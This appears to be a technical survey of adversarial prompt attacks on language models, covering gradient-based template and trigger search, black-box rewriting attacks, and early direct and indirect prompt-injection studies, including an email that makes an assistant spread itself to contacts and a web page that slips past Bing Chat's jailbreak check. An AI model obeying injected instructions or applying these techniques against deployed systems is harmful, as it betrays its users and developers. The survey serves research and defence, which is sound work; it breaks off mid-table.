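# Adversarial prompt attacks on language models: gradient search, black-box rewriting and injection through images

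## Prompt attacks: definitions, attacker access and measures of success

A prompt attack is an input crafted to make a language model err or follow an attacker's aim without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns input into output. The input may be a sentence, a web page, an email or a picture. This definition excludes data poisoning and other tampering with training. Some prompt attacks require a copy of the model and hours of computation, while others require only an email account.

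### How a model reads a prompt

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The language model then looks up each number's embedding, a long list of values that represents the token in all later calculation. The model uses the sequence so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

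*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance* (2024) sets out the notation common in papers on automated attacks. A prompt x is a sequence of n tokens, each of them a whole number from 1 to V, the size of the vocabulary. The probability of an output t with l tokens is a product of single steps:

P(t | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₗ | x, t₁, …, tₗ₋₁)

The loss is −log P(t | x), which shrinks as the output becomes more likely. If a model gives the two tokens of an output probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the output has a probability of 0.1 and a loss of about 2.3 in natural logarithms. An attacker who has chosen an output looks for the prompt with the lowest loss. Trying every prompt is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, just five free positions allow about 3 × 10²³ combinations. Most automated attacks therefore search for a low-loss prompt by testing only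 a tiny fraction of the combinations.

In a finished product, the prompt combines text from several sources. The developer supplies a system prompt, which states the model's task and lists its tools. The user types a request. If the product is an agent, a model that can call tools such as a search engine or a mail program, the software also adds whatever those tools return. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how a chat template joins these parts into one sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each begins and ends. Nothing in the model's architecture separates the parts, so the same calculation runs over the developer's instructions and an email from a stranger. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to this lack of isolation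 between trusted and untrusted text.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries stop this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Willison, a software developer who blogged about prompt injection in September 2022, wanted the same separation in GPT-3, with one parameter for instructions and others for data, but did not know whether anyone could build it. Three years later David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that the comparison misleads developers. A database treats commands and data differently by design, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model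 to prioritise text in certain positions, and they can mark outside content as data, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. This is an expert's judgement about current designs, not a proof, and it does not establish how often an attack on a particular model will work.

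### Four attacks on one email assistant

Researchers use four terms for the attacks that matter here, and they do not always use them alike.

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that a human reader would overlook but that makes a model give the wrong answer. The idea comes from image recognition. In text, the change may be a typo or a synonym, and the altered sentence need not contain any instruction. Prompt injection uses instructions in text or images to make the model follow the attacker instead of the developer or the user. The attacker can type these instructions into the product (direct injection) or plant them in material that the model retrieves (indirect injection). A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

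Suppose a company sells an email assistant that runs on a language model. The assistant labels incoming messages as junk or genuine, answers questions about the inbox and sends mail on the user's behalf.

| Attack | Attacker | Part of the input the attacker controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | A spammer | The wording of the spammer's own email | A few changed letters make the assistant label junk as genuine |
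| Direct prompt injection | The person using the assistant | The typed request | The assistant abandons its task and prints the developer's confidential system prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider who sends an email | The text of that email | The user asks for a summary of the inbox, and the assistant forwards invoices to the outsider |
| Jailbreak | The person using the assistant | The typed request | The assistant writes a fraudulent message of a kind its training should make it refuse |

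Direct injection and jailbreaking involve the same attacker and the same channel, which is one reason people confuse them. Direct injection overrides the instructions of one application, while jailbreaking overrides the refusals built into the model. Hofer and colleagues distinguish them by the attacker's objective. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, instead treats direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection as separate classes. Its index of attacks has no entry for jailbreaks and lists misuse among the violations that prompt injection can cause.

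Attacks can also combine these categories. An outsider's email can contain jailbreak text, so that a user who asked for nothing improper receives content the model should have refused. In other cases, injection is hard to distinguish from plain lying. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform for testing attacks and defences, describes cases in which the attacker's task is the same as the user's. If the user asks the assistant when a payment is due, an email with a false date can produce the wrong answer without containing any instructions, so a defence that looks for instructions will not detect it.

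### What the attacker can see and what the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute gradients. A gradient measures how a tiny change in each input number would raise or lower the loss. Tokens are whole numbers, which cannot change by tiny amounts, so the gradient only estimates the effect of swapping one token for another. That estimate still lets the attacker rank thousands of possible swaps without testing each one. Anyone can get white-box access to models whose developers publish the weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, by downloading them.

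With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Some services return token probabilities along with the text. If a spam filter's probability for "junk" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after a change of wording, the attacker learns that the change helped, even though the label is still "junk". If the service returns only text, the attacker may learn nothing from a failed attempt. The attacker must then keep trying until one succeeds or find another way to grade near misses, such as having a second language model score the replies.

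Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks up to October 2025. Nine assume white-box access, and 28 work under black-box conditions. The white-box group includes some papers in which the attacker uses output scores or poisons the training data; only six of the 37 generate attacks by gradient methods. Wang and colleagues also note that agents leak information through side channels. An attacker who can read an agent's logs, or see that it sent an email, learns something about the model's state without access to the model.

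Knowledge of the task is a separate matter. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the exact request and the surroundings in which the agent will handle it, down to file names and recipients, from one who knows only the kind of work the agent does. They express the first problem as a search for attacker-controlled text a that maximises

P(y* | C(f, a))

where y* is the output the attacker wants, f is the fixed part of the prompt (system prompt, user request and tool definitions) and C is the operation that embeds the attacker's text in, say, a retrieved email. For the second, the attacker gathers k sample cases and maximises the sum of the k probabilities with the same text a in each. The result is a universal attack, one string meant to work across many tasks.

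An attacker's knowledge of the task is independent of their access to the model. A colleague may know that the manager asks for a summary of unread mail every Monday but have no access to the weights, while a stranger with a downloaded copy of the model may know nothing about the task. A universal string can omit the names of the agent's tools and the format for calling them, because the agent's prompt already contains both. Hofer and colleagues assume that every attacker fully knows the system's design, including its prompt templates and tools. This assumption is normal in security research, though an outsider attacking a closed product would often have to guess some of these details.

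### Measures of success

The simplest measure of an attack on a classifier is the accuracy drop, which is the share of correct answers before the attack minus the share after it. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and its value depends on which attempts the denominator includes.

Suppose a model labels 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 90 right. An attacker then alters the reviews, which flips 36 of those 90 to the wrong label, while the ten that were wrong stay wrong. The attack success rate (ASR) is 36 out of 90, or 40%. Accuracy falls from 90% to 54%, a drop of 36 percentage points. Counting all errors after the attack would give 46%, but that would wrongly attribute to the attacker the ten mistakes the model made before the attack.

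The difference matters when comparing two unrelated methods that are both called PromptAttack. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) asks a model to reword a test sentence so that the same model misclassifies it. It computes ASR as in the example, over the sentences that the model classified correctly before the rewording. *PromptAttack* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses gradients to find prompt templates that cause misclassification. It reports the accuracy drop, which it in places calls the attack success rate, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable. This report calls the 2023 method "rewriting PromptAttack" and the 2022 method "gradient PromptAttack".

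Prompt injection has no correct label for the attacker to change, so researchers must decide what counts as success. Geng and colleagues check whether the model's response completes the attacker's task. Hofer and colleagues require the agent to carry out the action, so after each run a program checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the email was sent or the money moved. This test is stricter for agents, because an agent may say it will send a message and then fail to send it. It also doesn't rely on another model to judge success. When Hofer and colleagues used the small model GPT-5-mini to judge attacks on Qwen3-4B, it identified every successful attack, but only 52.3% of the attacks it marked as successful actually were. Both groups also report utility, which is how well the model performs the user's own task, because a system that refused every request would also resist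 every attack.

An attacker can often try more than once, which an average over attempts doesn't reflect. Success@N is the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts works. Hofer and colleagues tested universal injections against GPT-5, a leading model at the time of their experiments, on 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker task. The ASR was 4.7%. With four independent attempts to build an injection, at least one succeeded on 30% of the pairs. The second figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying, for example by sending the same company a new email every day.

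Transfer is success on a model other than the one used to build the attack. It matters most for closed models, where an attacker without gradients might prepare the attack on an open model and hope that it carries over. Transfer rates also depend on which attacks are counted. Hofer and colleagues tested transfer with injections for task pairs on which the original model had already proved vulnerable. This is a sensible way to isolate transfer, but the resulting rates overstate what an attacker would get from a new batch that included injections that fail on the original model.

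### The first studies of prompt injection

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (November 2022) made the first systematic measurements of direct injection, using OpenAI's GPT-3. They defined two goals. In goal hijacking, the attacker makes the model print a chosen string instead of doing the developer's task, such as correcting grammar. In prompt leaking, the attacker makes it print the developer's instructions. They wrote the attacks by hand, combined their parts systematically and ran them on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. The success rate was 58.6% for goal hijacking and 23.6% for prompt leaking.

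Both figures come from favourable settings. Prompt leaking succeeded between 2.9% and 23.6% of the time, depending on slight changes in the wording of the request, and a harmless target string succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 49.3% for a violent one. Perez and Ribeiro also found that the most capable of their five GPT-3 models was the easiest to hijack, and took this as a sign that better models may be more vulnerable. The other four were hijacked between 13.8% and 30.5% of the time. Five models from one company are weak evidence for a trend, and the weaker four did not follow it consistently, since babbage was hijacked more often than the larger curie.

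In Perez and Ribeiro's tests, the attacker entered the prompt directly. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attackers outside the conversation and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. They built mock applications on GPT-4 with access to search, email, an address book and a memory, and also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. In one mock application, an incoming email caused the assistant to look up the user's contacts and send them the same injection, as a computer worm would. In another, the assistant saved the injection to its memory, and it took effect again in a later session. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but similar text worked when it came from a web page.

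Greshake and colleagues often needed to state only a goal. When a prompt told Bing Chat to persuade the user, without saying how, the chatbot made small talk about the user's work and then gave a tailored invitation to click a link. The study showed that such attacks were possible but did not measure how often they succeeded. Its mock applications used prepared content, and the researchers stored the pages for Bing Chat on their own machines. Injections against GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger programs.

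The gradient PromptAttack builds on a different line of work, research into trigger words, which are short strings of tokens that change a model's answer when added to any input. Shi and colleagues published it in September 2022, two months before Perez and Ribeiro's paper. It targeted sentiment classifiers, so there were no developer's instructions to override and no user to deceive.

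## Gradient search for prompt templates: PromptAttack (2022)

Shi and colleagues attacked classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa, language models that Google released in 2018 and Facebook released in 2019. Both are masked language models, which are trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the words on either side. For each hidden token, they output a probability for every token in their vocabulary.

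Cloze prompting uses this ability to classify text. The developer writes a template, which is a fixed piece of text with a blank in it, and attaches it to each input. With the template "The movie is [blank]", the review "I like this movie" becomes "I like this movie. The movie is [blank]". The developer also needs a verbalizer, which assigns words to labels: "great" and "wonderful" might stand for positive, "terrible" and "bad" for negative. The probability of a label y is the sum of the probabilities of its words:

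P(y | prompt) = Σ P(blank = w | prompt), over all words w assigned to y

If the model gives "great" a probability of 0.30, "wonderful" 0.10, "terrible" 0.05 and "bad" 0.08, then the positive label totals 0.40 and the negative label 0.13, so the classifier predicts "positive". The remaining 0.47 belongs to words outside the verbalizer and does not affect the prediction.

Cloze prompting needs little labelled data and can work without changing the model's weights, but its accuracy depends heavily on the template's wording. PromptAttack (2022) exploits this dependence by using gradients to search for the template that lowers accuracy most.

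### From damaging typos to automatic templates

The search method began as a way to find damaging typos. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. HotFlip runs the classifier forward and backward once to compute the gradient of the loss, then uses it to estimate the effect of every possible character swap. It then looks for a set of swaps that work well together. By changing at most 10% of the characters, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

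Swapping whole words was much harder. A new word can change a sentence's meaning, so Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. Under these rules, they found 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, avoided the problem by adding words instead of replacing them. Their search for a universal trigger starts from a filler word repeated several times, averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and swaps in tokens that push the whole batch towards a chosen wrong label. They tested it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews. One three-word trigger cut a classifier's accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%, and another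 cut accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%. They excluded sentiment words from the search because making a negative review look positive by adding praise would prove little.

These triggers were mostly nonsense. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attributes this to the search procedure, which updates each position separately, so the words need not form a phrase. The triggers also worked on models not used in the search. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, single-word triggers cut one such model's accuracy in one category from about 91% to below 1%.

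*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same search to measure what BERT and RoBERTa had learned in training, which a badly worded template could hide. It fills the template with tokens that raise the probability of the true label, and the templates it selects make no sense to a human reader. On SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford treebank, BERT scored 63.2% with a hand-written template and 82.3% with AutoPrompt's. RoBERTa-large rose from 85.2% to 91.4%.

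AutoPrompt also chooses the verbalizer. It trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal representation of the blank, applies that classifier to every word in the vocabulary, and keeps the highest-scoring words for each label. Shi and colleagues reused this step and kept three words per label. For RoBERTa-large, the negative words included "incompetence" and the positive ones "marvelous". But "Ordnance" was a negative word for BERT and "Lens" was a positive one for the smaller RoBERTa-base, so some of the classifiers relied on odd associations even before they were attacked.

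### How the gradient ranks tokens

Suppose the search is about to replace the token in one position of the template. Let e_old be the embedding of the token now in that position, e_w the embedding of a candidate w, and g the gradient of log P(true label) with respect to the embedding in that position. If the logarithm changed in a straight line, the swap would give

log P(y | prompt with w) ≈ log P(y | prompt) + (e_w − e_old) · g

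where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The quantity e_old · g is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect their order. Dropping it leaves the score that both AutoPrompt and the gradient PromptAttack use:

score(w) = e_w · g

Shi and colleagues' gradient-based PromptAttack ranks tokens the same way AutoPrompt does, but shortlists those with the lowest scores instead of the highest.

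Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let g be (0.8, −0.5).

| Candidate | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.16 − 0.45 | −0.29 |
| B | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.80 − 0.05 | 0.75 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.4) | −0.48 − 0.20 | −0.68 |

AutoPrompt would choose B, and the gradient PromptAttack would choose C. If the old token's embedding is (0.5, 0.2), its score is 0.30, and the estimated changes in log probability are −0.59 for A, 0.45 for B and −0.98 for C. These changes rank the candidates in the same order as their scores. But a candidate's score alone does not show whether the swap helps the attacker. If the old token had scored −0.50, replacing it with A would raise the estimated log probability of the right answer by 0.21, even though A's score is negative.

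The estimate is rough because the true function is curved and two tokens' embeddings can lie far apart. Both methods therefore run the model on every shortlisted token before choosing one. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance* points out that the same ranking comes from the gradient with respect to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. GCG, a later attack on text-generating models, uses this form of the gradient.

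### Building the malicious template

Shi and colleagues used templates of five trigger tokens followed by the blank, with a shortlist of 100 candidates. They tried three ways of assembling the five tokens.

Random replacement picks one of the five positions at random, tries all 100 candidates there, and keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy on the training data. It then picks a position at random again, so it can miss a position altogether and leave the original filler in place. Shi and colleagues saw this happen, especially with little training data. After ten rounds, there is a 48% chance that at least one of the five positions has never been picked.

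Beam search fills the positions from left to right. It tests all 100 candidates at the first position and keeps the few best partial templates. For each remaining position, it extends every kept template with all 100 candidates and again keeps the few best. With a beam width of two, which Shi and colleagues use in their worked example, a five-token template requires 900 evaluations.

The first two variants produce gibberish that a person reading the template would notice. For the third, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, on the text of the training data. They had GPT-2 write a template starting from each shortlisted token and kept the one with the lowest training accuracy. The gradient is used only to choose the first word, so the search has far less control over the result.

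### Results on sentiment classification

The experiments used SST-2, IMDB film reviews, and short summaries of Amazon video game reviews. For each dataset, Shi and colleagues took 24,000 training examples and about 1,000 test examples, with equal numbers of positive and negative items. In a few-shot version, they searched with only 100 examples of each label. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The AutoPrompt column shows results for the baseline, a template built to help the classifier.

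| Training data | Dataset | Model | AutoPrompt | Random replacement | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | SST-2 | BERT-base | 82.30 | 44.61 | 49.08 |
| 24,000 | SST-2 | RoBERTa-base | 85.44 | 46.90 | 44.03 |
| 24,000 | SST-2 | RoBERTa-large | 89.79 | 42.43 | 33.02 |
| 24,000 | IMDB | RoBERTa-large | 84.45 | 43.23 | 49.69 |
| 24,000 | Amazon | RoBERTa-large | 87.23 | 42.00 | 46.90 |
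| 200 | SST-2 | RoBERTa-base | 80.16 | 49.08 | 40.48 |
| 200 | SST-2 | RoBERTa-large | 73.97 | 46.69 | 46.22 |
| 200 | Amazon | RoBERTa-base | 74.70 | 47.01 | 48.05 |
| 200 | Amazon | RoBERTa-large | 70.69 | 43.47 | 45.70 |
| 200 | IMDB | RoBERTa-base | 66.46 | 49.27 | 44.79 |
| 200 | IMDB | RoBERTa-large | 69.98 | 46.67 | 48.85 |

Every malicious template brought accuracy below 50%. The largest drop was on SST-2, where beam search reduced RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 89.79% to 33.02%. But beam search lowered accuracy more than random replacement did in only five of the eleven rows.

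Shi and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how natural the templates looked. Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token, so it is low for text that the model predicts well. On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, the beam-search template had a perplexity of 1,506 and left accuracy at 33%. The corresponding figures were 145 and 42% for random replacement, and 77 and 49% for GPT-2. More fluent templates therefore did less harm. This trade-off is plausible because requiring fluency rules out most of the strings that a search could use, but the evidence is only one template from each of three different procedures.

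### What accuracy near 50% shows

With two equally common labels, a classifier that ignores the review and always answers "negative" scores 50%. Nine of the ten results with full training data are between 42% and 50%. The malicious templates therefore made the classifier useless, but in most cases they did little more than stop it from using the review.

Some templates may have made the classifier give the same answer for every sentence. The SST-2 results list an accuracy of 49.08% for BERT with beam search, for few-shot RoBERTa-base with random replacement, and for the GPT-2 template. A course handout from Stanford counts 428 negative and 444 positive sentences in the development set of the two-label treebank, so a classifier that always answered "negative" would get 428 out of 872 right, or 49.08%. Other accuracies in the table also match whole numbers of sentences out of 872, such as 783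 for the 89.79% baseline. Shi and colleagues do not say that they tested on this set or that any classifier gave a single answer throughout, but the arithmetic makes both likely. The GPT-2 template also contains two clearly negative adjectives. Wallace and colleagues excluded such words from their triggers, while Shi and colleagues describe no such filter.

Accuracy well below 50%, such as the 33.02% result, is harder to achieve because the same five tokens must make positive reviews look negative and negative reviews look positive. Wallace and colleagues used a separate trigger for each direction. The 33.02% result also shows that the classifier's output still depended on the review, since swapping its two labels would give 67% accuracy.

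The procedure for random replacement makes its results look slightly stronger than they are. The algorithm measures accuracy on the test set after each round and finally keeps the template with the lowest score, which favours templates that scored low by chance. Shin and colleagues chose AutoPrompt's templates on separate development data and used the test set only afterwards. If a classifier labelled each of 872 sentences by coin toss, the lowest accuracy in fifty independent attempts would typically be about 46%. Chance could therefore account for results of 46% to 50%, but not for those near 42% or for the fall from 89.79%.

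Shi and colleagues report a success rate of 56.77 points for RoBERTa-large on SST-2, measured as the drop from AutoPrompt's accuracy of 89.79%. The share of correct answers that the attack turned wrong must be higher than 56.77%. It is 63% (56.77 out of 89.79) if none of the initially wrong answers became right, and 75% if all of them did. The paper's figures are not enough to determine where in this range the true value lies.

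The size of the reported drop also depends on the baseline, AutoPrompt's template, which was itself found by searching for the best wording. BERT scored 63.2% on SST-2 with the template that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. From that baseline, the fall to 44.61% is about 19 points instead of the reported 37.69. Shi and colleagues also ran no test with five randomly chosen tokens, which would have shown how much of the drop came from the gradient search and how much from filling the template with arbitrary tokens.

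The baseline also makes the paper's comparison of model sizes misleading. In the few-shot tests on SST-2 and Amazon, RoBERTa-large was less accurate under attack than RoBERTa-base in three of the four comparisons. But its accuracy dropped less because it started from a lower score, so the paper reported a higher success rate against RoBERTa-base and suggested that RoBERTa-large had overfitted.

The attacker also needs the model's weights and control of the template. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the first requirement and propose a black-box version as future work. The second is harder to meet, because the developer normally controls the template. A developer might copy a malicious template from a public collection, but a classifier that gets half its answers wrong would fail the first check on a few dozen labelled reviews. The experiments are better evidence that cloze prompts are fragile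 than that products using them were in danger.

### Triggers that carry over to models trained later

Five months earlier, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) had described an attack with more realistic assumptions in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*. They put the trigger in the text to be classified, which an outsider such as a spammer does control. Their attacker has the public version of RoBERTa-large and some ordinary text, but knows nothing about the developer's task, data or finished classifier.

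Without a task, the attacker has no true labels. Xu, Chen and colleagues instead used the task the model was originally trained on, filling in blanks. They hid a word in each of 512 Wikipedia passages, then used the same gradient estimate and a beam search to look for a trigger that made the model least likely to recover the word. Next, as a developer would, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, continuing its training on specific tasks with cloze templates. The six datasets covered sentiment, news topics, hate speech, fake news and fake reviews. For most tasks, they used only 16 examples of each label.

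The triggers still worked after this further training. The best set, with five tokens per trigger, had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 49.9% over the six datasets. ASR is the share of texts, among those the classifier had labelled correctly, for which at least one of three triggers changed the answer. Three random strings of five words, scored in the same way, succeeded 17.7% of the time on average and 33.0% of the time on the sentiment treebank. An attacker could therefore get about a third of the best set's average ASR without any search. The results also varied greatly with the developer's template. On news topics, the mean ASR was 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 38.3 points.

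Many of the triggers looked like button and menu text from web pages. Xu, Chen and colleagues suspect that such text remained in RoBERTa's training data and left the model with false associations. If so, other models trained on web text should have the same weakness, and the same triggers did succeed about 41% of the time against classifiers built on BERT-large.

Conventional fine-tuning, which replaces the cloze template with a new output layer, removed most of the vulnerability. Triggers designed for models trained this way succeeded 9.3% of the time on average, compared with 7.0% for random words. Xu, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the fact that conventional fine-tuning greatly changes the representation on which the answer depends, while cloze prompting stays so close to the pretraining task that the pretrained model's weakness remains. More training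 examples also made the triggers less effective.

A simple filter that deletes any word whose removal lowers the perplexity of the text also helped. On the sentiment treebank, it cut the success rate of the best triggers from 62.6% to 14.4% and lowered accuracy on clean text by 2.5 points. On hate speech, accuracy on clean text fell by 5 points.

A filter of this kind gives the attacker a reason to make triggers more fluent. *LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024) added a second term to the loss that rewards trigger tokens for being predictable from the tokens before them. A weight α sets the balance between effectiveness and fluency. This is a more direct test of the trade-off that Shi and colleagues saw, because the search procedure stays the same while α changes. More weight on fluency generally made triggers less effective, but on each of the six datasets some value of α beat the version without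 the fluency term. With the best α, five-token triggers changed more than 70% of correct answers on every dataset. These figures are optimistic because the best α was chosen after the results were known. Human judges still found the triggers unnatural.

Xu and Wang also inserted triggers made on RoBERTa-large into inputs for GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model. Between 24% and 64% of its correct answers changed, depending on the dataset. The highest figure was for fake news detection, where GPT-3.5 was right only 54.87% of the time without an attack, so many of those correct answers may have been close to guesses. They did not compare the triggers with random words on GPT-3.5. Work on universal triggers has continued, and *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals* (2026) seeks triggers that make large language models less useful in general.

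### Attacking a hand-written template without gradients

*COVER* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) supplied a black-box attack on templates of the kind that Shi and colleagues had proposed. The attacker sees only the classifier's final label. COVER damages a hand-written template with ten simple rules, such as inserting typos, swapping words, moving the blank and adding negative words. It starts with the negative words, then applies other rules at random until the label changes, with up to 30 tries per sentence. It also records which damaged templates have worked and tries the two most successful ones first on the next sentence.

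Tan and colleagues tested COVER on eight datasets, using classifiers trained on eight examples per label. The average ASR was 96% for BERT-base and 94.1% for RoBERTa-base. For RoBERTa-large, the paper's text gives an average of 75.3%, but the values in the results table average 79.3% and range from 27.7% on a hate speech dataset to 99.8% on SST-2.

These percentages are higher than any in Shi and colleagues' paper, but they measure an easier task. The gradient PromptAttack has to find one template that makes the model fail across a whole test set, while COVER can make a new template for every sentence and stop as soon as one works. If each try had an independent 10% chance of changing the label, 30 tries would succeed 96% of the time. Tan and colleagues' comparison also suggests that repeated tries explain much of COVER's success. Without its memory of earlier successes, the attack still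 reached 99.8% on SST-2 with BERT-base, against 100% with it. The memory mainly reduced the number of queries, by about half in that case.

COVER works without the model's weights but requires even more control over the template, because the attacker must be able to rewrite it before each prediction. An attacker who can do this sits between the developer's software and the model, and could usually change the answer directly.

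## Rewriting test sentences with the model under attack: PromptAttack (2023)

PromptAttack (Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the model under attack to reword the test sentence and leaves the developer's template unchanged. The attacker therefore needs no gradients, only the sentence's correct label and ordinary access to the model, such as a paid account.

### The request and the nine edits

Each request has three parts. The first gives the original sentence and its correct label. The second sets the objective, which is to write a new sentence that keeps the original meaning but is classified under a different label. The third, the guidance, contains an instruction to make one kind of edit and output only the new sentence. In tasks that compare two sentences, the model rewrites only one of them.

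PromptAttack uses nine kinds of edit. At the character level, the model misspells up to two words, changes up to two letters, or adds up to two characters, which may form a smiley, to the end of the sentence. At the word level, it replaces up to two words with synonyms, deletes up to two words that add nothing, or inserts up to two neutral words. At the sentence level, it appends a random username, paraphrases the sentence, or changes its syntax.

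Several of these edits come from older attack programs. One of them, TextBugger, finds the words that most affect the classifier's output and then misspells them. PromptAttack's request leaves the model to choose the words without measuring how much each one affects its answer.

Xu and colleagues add two refinements. The few-shot variant puts five examples of the chosen edit into the request, each showing a sentence before and after the edit. The ensemble variant makes all nine edits to each sentence, tries every result on the victim model, and keeps the successful rewrite that is most similar to the original.

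### The fidelity filter

A rewrite that changes the meaning of a sentence may also change its correct label, and then the model has made no mistake. Xu and colleagues therefore pass each rewrite x̃ of a sentence x through a fidelity filter g:

g(x, x̃) = x̃ if h_word ≤ τ₁ and h_BERT ≥ τ₂; otherwise x

Here h_word is the share of words changed, and h_BERT is BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. To compute BERTScore, RoBERTa-large first turns each word of both sentences into an embedding that reflects its context. For each word in the original, the program finds the most similar word in the rewrite, and it averages these similarities to get p. The same calculation from the rewrite to the original gives q. The score is

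h_BERT = 2pq / (p + q)

If p is 0.96 and q is 0.92, the score is 0.940.

For character and word edits, τ₁ is 15%, so the model can change two words only if the sentence has at least 14. Sentence-level edits have no such limit. The BERTScore threshold τ₂ ranges from 0.924 to 0.938 depending on the task.

The attack success rate (ASR) uses the filtered text:

ASR = Σ 1[f(x) = y] · 1[f(g(x, x̃)) ≠ y] / Σ 1[f(x) = y]

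The sums run over the test set, f is the model's answer, y is the correct label, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. When the filter rejects a rewrite, the original sentence replaces it and the attack counts as a failure.

### Results on GLUE

Xu and colleagues used five tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. SST-2 is the sentiment task from the previous section. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. In RTE and MNLI, it judges whether one text follows from another. MNLI has two test sets, which makes six in all. They attacked the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's open model Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights.

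PromptAttack's baselines were two existing collections of adversarial examples, which Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) describe in *aiXamine*. AdvGLUE (2021) combines examples written by people with automatic typos, synonym swaps and paraphrases that targeted BERT and similar models. The version used in *aiXamine* has 576 prompts. AdvGLUE++ (2023) has 38,054 prompts from five word-level attacks on the open models Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna.

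The table gives the average ASR over the six test sets, in per cent.

| Victim | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | Ensemble | Ensemble with few-shot examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.58 | 9.77 | 50.82 | 40.08 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.76 | 10.36 | 63.20 | 61.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.51 | 6.64 | 42.54 | 48.34 |

On GPT-3.5, PromptAttack's strongest variant had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 48.34% across six test sets, compared with 25.51% for AdvGLUE. SST-2 raises both averages, with ASRs of 75.23% for PromptAttack and 33.04% for AdvGLUE. Without it, the averages are 43% and 24%.

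The few-shot examples seem to have made GPT-3.5 more successful mainly by helping it write sentences that passed the filter. With the filter off, the ensemble's ASR was 59.90% without the examples and 59.15% with them. The examples had the opposite effect on Llama 2 7B, which copied their layout and returned the old sentence, an arrow and the new sentence. The filter rejected many of these outputs.

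The filter is also the main reason AdvGLUE++ scored so low. Without the 15% limit on changed words, its ASR on GPT-3.5 was 39.23% instead of 6.64%, and on RTE it reached 51.78%, compared with 43.39% for the rewriting PromptAttack. But many of its sentences are garbled. In one about a rock band's last concert in Vermont, the attack replaced "Vermont" with "green" and scrambled the word "concert".

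Two simple defences did little to protect GPT-3.5. A filter that rejects text with high perplexity lowered the average ASR only from 48.34% to 47.72%, because the rewrites read almost as naturally as the originals. When GPT-3.5 had to reason step by step before answering, the ASR on SST-2 rose from 76.98% to 85.74%.

The Llama 2 results are less reliable than those for GPT-3.5. On QNLI, the ensemble's attack success rate against Llama 2 7B was about 5% without solved examples in the task instructions and 88% with them. Xu and colleagues suspect that the examples confused the smaller model. Their paper does not report accuracy on the original sentences, so readers can't tell how many of Llama 2's correct answers were guesses that any edit might have changed.

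### How much nine attempts add

Xu and colleagues also measured each edit separately on GPT-3.5. The table gives the ASR in per cent, with and without few-shot examples in the request.

| Edit | SST-2, without | SST-2, with | Six test sets, without | Six test sets, with |
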